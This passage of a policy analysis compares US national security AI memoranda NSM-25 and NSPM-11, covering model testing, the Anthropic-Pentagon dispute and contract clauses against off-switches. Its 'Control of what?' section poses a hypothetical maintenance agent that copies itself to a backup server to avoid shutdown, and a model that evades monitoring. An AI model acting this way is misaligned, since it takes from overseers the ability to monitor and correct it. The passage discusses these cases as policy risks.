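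The Action Plan addressed loss of control more directly than NSM-25 in one respect. It recommended a research program on interpretability, AI control systems and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Biden's list of research subjects included interpretability but not control. The program had the same weakness as Biden's version, since the plan gave it no deadline or funding.

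Testing expanded most in the memorandum's last month. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's priorities. The agreements now covered five companies instead of two, though not Meta. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reported that CAISI would test models before and after release, and that developers could provide versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

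NIST was also still working on guidance. In May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, one of its managers, said she expected a cybersecurity framework for AI that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The framework would be accompanied by "control overlays", which are sets of security measures adapted to particular kinds of AI systems, such as limits on who can reach their data. The term does not refer to loss of control.

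### How a forecast from January 2025 fared

In *The National Security Memo on AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) reviewed the memorandum just before Trump took office and predicted what would happen to each part. He counted more than 80 required tasks. He wrote that Trump could rescind the whole memorandum, repeal only some provisions, or informally tell agency heads to stop or change their work.

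Shaw's most accurate prediction was that the safety provisions might survive because they placed no compulsory duties on companies. The testing program did survive. He also expected Trump to build on the orders about electricity and data centers, and the Action Plan did so. He called the future of skilled immigration uncertain, and the administration later introduced a payment for H-1B visas.

Shaw thought Trump would probably cut the provisions on bias first, but they remained in the text until Trump rescinded the whole memorandum in June 2026. Shaw also thought the administration might revise or repeal M-24-10, leaving the Framework unable to draw on its list of uses affecting people's rights. OMB did replace M-24-10, but this may not have settled which list the Framework then referred to.

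Shaw expected Trump's response to the memorandum to be a useful early sign of his policy on AI and national security. But Trump left it in place for more than 16 months. Agencies may have received informal instructions to ignore parts of it during that time. Such instructions would leave little trace, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agency dropped an order or carried it out in secret.

The fact that testing continued is also weak evidence that NSM-25 caused it. The institute had signed its first agreements and tested Claude before the memorandum was issued, and by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview had given officials a more pressing reason to test. The memorandum's influence is clearest in the TRAINS Taskforce and the draft guidelines, because NIST cited it in both. Without the memorandum, the institute would probably still have tested o1, but it might have found it harder to get other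 departments to lend their experts.

### The main tasks

The table covers only a fraction of Shaw's 80 assignments. "Unknown" means that the evidence does not show whether an agency completed the task. The agency may have done so in secret, or in public without attracting much notice.

| Task | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate testing across agencies | Done | The TRAINS Taskforce began in November 2024 and was still growing in May 2026 |
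| Seek tests of two frontier models before release | Done, if the earlier Claude test counts | The institute tested o1 after the signing, and Claude just before it |
| Test for autonomy | Partly done | Both institutes tested AI development; the British one tested resistance to shutdown; neither measured what models do unasked |
| Issue guidance for developers | Partly done | A second draft came out in January 2025; it leaves out accidents |
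| Develop or recommend benchmarks | Partly done | The o1 tests used public benchmarks in hacking, biology and machine learning; mathematics is unknown |
| Build classified NSA tests of hacking ability | Unknown | NSA experts helped with the unclassified tests of o1 |
| Build and run nuclear and radiological tests | Partly done | The Department of Energy worked with Anthropic and joined TRAINS; its reports to the president are unknown |
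| Plan and pilot classified chemical and biological tests | Unknown | The departments concerned joined TRAINS, but that does not show that they wrote the roadmap or set up the pilot |
| Issue each department's rules for national security AI | Unknown | Departments could keep some or all of their rules classified |
| List high-impact uses every year | Unknown | The lists go to the White House, with no duty to publish them |
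| Publish yearly waiver counts | Unknown | Published totals would settle it |
| Review intelligence priorities | Unknown | Shaw expected the White House to finish before Trump's inauguration |
| Bring foreign AI experts to the country | Dropped, at least in part | Trump made new H-1B petitions much more expensive |
| Write a strategy on international norms | Unknown | The State Department's deadline fell a month after Trump took office |
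| Report to the president on all tasks | Unknown for most agencies | USAID had largely ceased to exist before its report was due |

The nuclear tests are the best example of secret work that was partly made public. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to assess its models for nuclear risk. The two built a classifier, a program that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones such as a student's homework. In preliminary tests, the classifier was right 96 percent of the time. The partnership shows that the government had some ability to test for nuclear risk. But it began before Biden signed the memorandum, so it is not evidence that the Department of Energy met the 30-day limit on its evaluations or sent the president its yearly assessment.

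The departments' own rules on AI would be better evidence of everyday practice. Biden wanted departments to keep these rules unclassified and publish them as far as feasible, after the national security adviser had seen them. If a department published rules in mid-2025 that followed the AI Framework, that would be strong evidence that it took the memorandum seriously under Trump. If it published nothing, it might have ignored the order, or written the rules and classified them.

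Waiver counts would help less, because a count of zero could mean that an agency's officials had stopped treating the safeguards as binding and saw no need for waivers. A dozen waivers would at least show that officials were applying the Framework.

On 21 July 2025, agency heads owed the president detailed reports on every task, and those reports are the documents most likely to settle these questions. The next round was due in July 2026, about six weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum, so at most one full set can exist. Congressional committees could ask for it to learn which orders the agencies had carried out and which they had dropped without announcing it.

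## The 2026 replacement and what it changed

Section 3(f) of NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The new memorandum is much shorter. It contains nothing on visas, synthetic DNA or construction permits, and its fifteen addressees do not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs CAISI. It also refers to the Department and Secretary of Defense as the Department and Secretary of War, the names the Trump administration uses.

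### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House text groups Trump's policy under four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under adaptation, they must use commercial and open-source systems from a range of large and small suppliers. They may customize a system or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

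Assurance is the pillar that deals with safety. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and make sure that it is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that no company or adversary can switch it off. Under the accountability pillar, they may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias" or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

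Trump set two deadlines for most of the work, 90 days (3 September 2026) and 120 days (3 October).

| Due | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, then review it every year | Pentagon |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | No office named |
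| 3 September | Plan for enough computing power, including a test range for AI | The president's science adviser and OMB |
| 3 October | Change buying procedures to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models | Pentagon, Energy, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence |
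| 3 October | Start exchanges for sharing data and models | The same four |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | Write and introduce a training curriculum | Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | Pentagon, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence |
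| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence |

The partnerships are meant partly to stop distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a cheaper copy of a model on the original's answers. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out that Trump had not explained how the reserve of experts would work, and wondered whether companies that want contracts might come to be expected to lend staff to the government.

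### Ninety days without a rulebook

The old rules lapsed on the day Trump signed, and their replacement was not due until September. In the meantime, the only White House bans on uses of AI in national security were the three in the accountability pillar.

Other laws and Directive 3000.09 still applied. It is less clear whether the rules that individual departments had written under NSM-25 survived. "Associated guidance" plainly includes the AI Framework, and a lawyer could argue that it also includes the departments' rules. But section 3(e) directs agency heads to update their policies once the new guidance is out, which makes most sense if they still have policies to update.

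Four days after NSPM-11 was signed, EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that it had no framework to replace the one it abolished. The memorandum tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives little information on how to do so.

EPIC described the text correctly but did not mention section 3(c), which orders the new governance policy, with "implementation and reporting requirements". That policy should match M-25-21, the civilian rules, as far as is appropriate. M-25-21 has minimum practices for high-impact AI, so a close copy would bring back much of what the AI Framework required of agencies, but not the nine bans, because the civilian rules have no such list. How much of EPIC's objection still applies depends on what the committee and OMB wrote.

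EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's reference to laws on the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Many of those protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. A president cannot remove constitutional rights with a memorandum, and another sentence in the same pillar requires agencies to respect the Constitution without limiting this to citizens. But an official in a hurry might take the narrower phrase as the rule.

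### The two memoranda compared

The middle column includes the AI Framework, since NSM-25 left most of its detailed rules to that document.

| Subject | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Adopt frontier AI quickly, with safeguards that should give officials confidence | Adopt it "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers |
| Model testing | Voluntary tests before release, led by a civilian institute; classified tests by the NSA and Energy; agencies evaluate what they use | Agencies test what they use; no tests of commercial models before release |
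| Prohibited uses | Nine, most with conditions or exceptions | Three: censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Waivers | Set aside safeguards for up to a year, renewable; yearly public counts | Keep a contract that an agency would otherwise have to end, for up to a year; no public count |
| Human rights language | Human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and privacy | Civil liberties, privacy and the Constitution; no mention of human rights |
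| Autonomous weapons | Leaves Directive 3000.09 as it was | Orders an update and yearly reviews |
| Nuclear decisions | Bars agencies from removing people from critical steps | Not mentioned |
| Suppliers | Buy faster and make it easier for new companies to compete | Use several vendors; let none of them disable a system; drop those that repeatedly conflict with policy |
| Research | AI safety, including interpretability and formal methods | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability |

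The most serious losses are the two bans that had no exceptions. One required human involvement in the president's nuclear decisions, and the other required a person to make final decisions on immigration and entry to the country. Dropping the nuclear clause does not give AI control of the arsenal, since the clause had reaffirmed an older American policy and Trump has since agreed with Xi that major military operations need human involvement. But the clause also covered the steps that inform the president, such as early warning of incoming missiles, and a promise about starting operations does not clearly cover those steps.

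The immigration ban has no such backing. Under the AI Framework, if software flagged a visiting engineer, an officer had to make the final decision to turn the engineer away. NSPM-11 does not require this, so the engineer's protection depends on other laws and on what the Department of Homeland Security decides.

Both presidents allowed waivers, but for nearly opposite purposes. Biden let an agency skip a safeguard that got in the way of a mission, while Trump lets an agency keep a supplier whose conduct breaks his policy if it needs the product badly enough. Agency heads must report each exception to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, whereas Biden's officers had three days to report theirs.

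### Why the experts disagree about how much changed

NSM-25 was less cautious than Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) implied when it called NSPM-11 a decisive shift from "cautious governance first" to speed of adoption. Sullivan had introduced NSM-25 with a speech about agencies being too slow, and most of its orders were meant to make them move faster.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change. He argued in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, that experts from both parties have long supported human responsibility through the chain of command. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, took a similar view in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. He did not see "a dramatic break"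 and approved of the emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. According to the same article, Horowitz helped write the Biden-era policies, so he may be quick to see similarities to them in the new text. He still worried about whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy on responsible AI.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association wrote in September 2026 that NSPM-11 and the order of 2 June showed the administration becoming more careful. He attributed the change to advanced models getting around the limits their programmers had set and to the quarrel with Anthropic.

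These judgments conflict less than they seem to because each writer used a different baseline. Klare compared NSPM-11 with Trump's 2025 orders, which treated regulation as an obstacle, so its demand for rigorous testing was new. EPIC compared it with the AI Framework, much of which is missing. Horowitz looked at the broad principles, which did survive. EPIC's comparison is the most useful for people whom an agency's software might misjudge, because principles don't protect anyone without rules to apply them.

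Klare was less convincing when he counted the ban on unlawful surveillance among the new restraints, because it did not require agencies that were obeying the law to stop anything. Two of Biden's bans had the same defect.

### Did NSM-25 slow the agencies down?

In NSPM-11, Trump blamed "previous administrations" for bureaucracy that held back AI adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The White House fact sheet attributed both problems to NSM-25.

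The complaint about bureaucracy has some basis. The AI Framework required twelve practices for every high-impact system, along with boards, inventories and yearly reports. Biden's staff created waivers because they expected these rules to delay urgent work. But neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet names any project that NSM-25 delayed.

The fact sheet contains some evidence against the complaint. It highlights the Pentagon's announcement in May 2026 of agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force that month, but its rules were not much of an obstacle, perhaps because they allowed the expansion or because officials had stopped paying attention to them.

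An October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, suggests that safeguards had little influence at the Pentagon in general. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that it had adopted in 2021. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, most of the teams had taken at least first steps, but four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The officials asked for more access to people who understood the guidelines, and the division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles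 are separate from NSM-25. Still, these findings do not suggest that safety rules had brought the department to a standstill.

The charge about single vendors is harder to reconcile with what Biden ordered. Section 4.1(e) of NSM-25 directed agencies to buy AI faster and to give companies without experienced contracting teams a real chance to compete. The procurement working group had until 22 May 2025, four months into Trump's term, to make its recommendations. If federal purchasing was no better a year later, Trump's officials shared the responsibility. His new order to revise procurement within 120 days overlaps with much of Section 4.1(e).

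The administration has a stronger argument in that slow accreditation can make agencies dependent on one supplier. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model approved for classified networks. When approval takes a long time, the first company to get it has no approved competitors in the meantime, and agencies build their work around its product. But accreditation was slow before NSM-25, and Biden had told agencies to speed it up. He also encouraged them to share the same models, a practice that Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had warned could lock the government into particular developers. Trump kept model sharing, in the form of exchanges for models that many agencies can use.

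To show that NSM-25 itself caused delay, the administration could publish how long comparable systems took to reach users before October 2024, while the memorandum was in force, and after June 2026. If times rose after the AI Framework's practices took effect in April 2025 and fell after they ended, the data would support Trump's argument.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

Trump did not name Anthropic in NSPM-11, but Shanahan told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that the memorandum came out of the dispute with the company. In February 2026 Anthropic raised questions about reports that the military had used Claude in planning attacks on Venezuela and Iran. It was also negotiating its contract, and insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

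Neither side gave way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI. Anthropic maintained that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates basic rights. In March, Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which keeps a company out of military contracts. Trump ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts.

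In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

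Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic admits building into Claude would stop the model from doing work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

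Henderson's point is strong as a matter of ordinary language. A customer who knows in advance what a product will refuse to do can plan around it or buy another, which isn't possible with a hidden flaw. The majority answers that a company that can change the restrictions once can change them again, possibly in the middle of a war.

### The clause against off-switches

NSPM-11 is meant to prevent a repeat of the dispute. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system the agencies depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

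The case for this is good. If a supplier can switch off a targeting tool remotely, the army using it depends on the supplier's goodwill and computer security, because a foreign hacker who broke into the supplier's systems could switch it off too.

The wording is broad, however, because it forbids companies to have the capability, whether or not they would use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, so an agency can be sure of meeting the requirement only by running the model on machines the government controls. The text also leaves open whether a refusal that the company trained into the model before delivery counts as preventing its use. The appeals court treated such refusals as a risk to operations. If agencies take the same view, the clause covers the model's behavior as well as the company's ability to turn it off.

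It is also unclear which actions the approval condition covers. In the memorandum, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows the words about modifying a system and may apply only to them. The fact sheet applies it to disabling and degrading as well, which is more sensible because a company could then shut down a faulty system if the agency agreed.

Section 3(b) separately directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. Crowell & Moring and Breaking Defense described this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their AI. Given the background, officials will probably apply it that way, but the text is vaguer. None of the pillars forbids a company from negotiating limits openly before it signs a contract, though the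 vague wording may still discourage companies from trying.

The exceptions show how much the government still wanted Anthropic's products. The NSA was using Claude Mythos when Trump signed, and Breaking Defense thought the waivers would allow that to continue. Lawyers and former officials disagreed in Breaking Defense about how else the clause could be used. Shanahan thought that if the administration lost in court, it could cite NSPM-11 to cancel Anthropic's contracts again. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considered that unlikely and saw the memorandum as preparation for the next dispute. She said it would change little until agencies wrote it into individual contracts.

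Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, separated two questions in his half of the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz: who controls a system after the government has bought it, and who decides what it may lawfully do. With the clause, Trump answered the first in the government's favor but left the second unsettled. The company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress all have some claim to decide it, and Nguyen wanted Congress to do so.

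### Control of what?

On paper, NSPM-11 deals with loss of control better than NSM-25 did. It requires every AI system the agencies adopt to be steerable and controllable, and it provides no waiver from either requirement. It defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A system that pursues aims nobody gave it, or that its operators cannot correct, would not meet these requirements.

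In the earlier example, a maintenance agent copies itself to a backup server to avoid a shutdown. None of NSM-25's nine risks would have prompted the agency to look for this. NSPM-11 repairs this omission, the worst in Biden's text, by requiring the agency to ask whether it can monitor and correct the agent. An unmonitored copy would clearly break that requirement.

Agencies must assure only that systems "are designed to be" steerable and controllable, and a supplier might satisfy that by describing the design. The sentence on testing says tests should secure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but it doesn't mention steerability or controllability. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could include those two in the standard testing methods due in October, but Trump did not tell them to. He also did not ask for any test of deception or of how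 often a model exceeds its instructions.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether through malfunction or attack, but the term appears nowhere in the orders. The term may appear in the classified annex. Either way, the definition would not cover the maintenance agent, because that agent performs very well.

Section 5(d) orders agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities. This is more direct than Biden's list of safety subjects, which an agency could have satisfied by studying only fake videos. The section sets no deadline and provides no dedicated funding.

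The rest of the text suggests that Trump's staff were thinking mainly about suppliers and adversaries. A short reference to laws and policies follows the words "steerable, and controllable", and the clause against off-switches comes next. The opening section promises soldiers "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", meaning that systems will start and keep running. A company that interferes with a system can lose its contracts, while an agency that deploys a system it cannot stop faces only the general accountability of its own commanders. Hegseth had also said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as KJZZ reported. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, so the official who would apply much of NSPM-11 had already put speed ahead of steerability.

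The two kinds of control can also conflict. Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model has begun to evade monitoring at several commercial customers, and wants to suspend it everywhere. Before suspending a copy that an intelligence agency relies on, the developer must find an official with the authority to approve, even though it may know more about the model than anyone in the agency. NSPM-11 sets up no emergency procedure for getting that approval. A good contract could solve the problem by leaving authority over suspension with the government and giving the developer a contact who is available at any hour.

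NSPM-11's definitions do cover loss of control, then, but it gives agencies few means of finding out whether they have lost it.

### The order of 2 June and the old testing role

Under NSM-25, agencies evaluated the AI systems they used, and the AI Safety Institute separately tested commercial models before release. NSPM-11 leaves out the Institute's testing. Nguyen wrote that the new approach moves testing "in-house", away from NIST's civilian testers, but this conflates the two kinds of testing, since agencies already evaluated the systems they used. He also expected the new arrangements to include independent evaluation. The AI Framework had required this where practicable, but the phrase "independent evaluation" does not appear in NSPM-11.

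Trump had addressed commercial models three days earlier in an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the Arms Control Association, the order lets the NSA decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model" and directs it to set up a process through which developers can voluntarily submit these systems for independent review and fix any flaws before release. The order also calls for a clearinghouse in which government and industry find and fix weaknesses in important software. The background was Anthropic's Mythos and the expectation that other companies, including Chinese ones, would soon have similar models.

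This brings back the central idea of NSM-25's section 3.3, a review of powerful models before public release, and keeps it voluntary. It also sets a threshold for which models should be reviewed, which Biden had left to a loose definition.

The order appears to cover far fewer subjects than NSM-25. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for assessing cyber capabilities. NSM-25 also covered biological and chemical weapons, nuclear risk and autonomy. A hacking test gives some evidence of whether an agent could break out of its surroundings, but it does not show whether the agent would try and gives no information about pathogens.

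Choosing the NSA has advantages because its experts know how real attacks work and Biden had already assigned it the classified testing of models' hacking abilities. But Buchanan had argued that companies cooperated with the AI Safety Institute because it offered expertise and had no power over them. The NSA is a spy agency that also buys AI, so a developer that submits a model there is showing it to a possible customer whose parent department can blacklist the developer.

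CAISI can fill some of the gaps, because its agreements with five companies, concluded or renegotiated by May 2026, do not depend on NSM-25. But the rescission removed the orders that made its work part of a government-wide system. Other agencies no longer have to send it their safety results within 30 days, and it no longer has to report to the president each year on what the tests found. A future commerce secretary could end the testing without contradicting any presidential memorandum. The arrangement is more fragile than Biden's, and dangers other than hacking are more likely to go unexamined.

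### What had come out by December 2026

The revision of Directive 3000.09 is the most important test of NSPM-11's intentions. According to the Department of War, the 2023 version requires human judgment over the use of force and proof that weapons work under realistic conditions. Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's ethical principles. Horowitz noted that the Pentagon had planned an update before Trump ordered one. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul, and that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

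The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that it should settle what "autonomous weapons" means, since nobody could agree. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the update and kept it internal. Keeping it internal would make the policy less transparent, because the 2023 version is public.

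In April, before NSPM-11, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as expecting a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, and concedes that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon responded that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future. But a person who monitors has much less time to prevent a mistake than one who has to start the action, and the revised directive will have to specify whether monitoring counts as appropriate human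 judgment.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo gave the command's planners until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to get it running. Under the memo, the secretary can "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary law. The Pentagon therefore had a timetable for building the force before any new version of the rules that would govern it was public.

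On 29 September Trump and six technology companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, one of the six, signed four days after a court had confirmed that the Pentagon could treat it as a supply chain risk. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord covers only how companies run their own affairs, so it does not replace any of the agency rules that ended with NSM-25. An honest auditor might still catch a dangerous model earlier than a government test just before release would.

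Both of the Council on Foreign Relations' writers looked to Congress to supply what NSPM-11 lacks. Nguyen wanted lawmakers to use the annual defense and intelligence bills to put the ban on unlawful surveillance and the new weapons rules into law and to fund independent evaluation. To do that, Congress needs to know what agencies are doing with AI, and a later order may make it harder to find out. On 20 November Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, Crowell & Moring reports. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. An AI company asked by a committee how an intelligence agency uses its model would have to notify the White House before it could safely answer.
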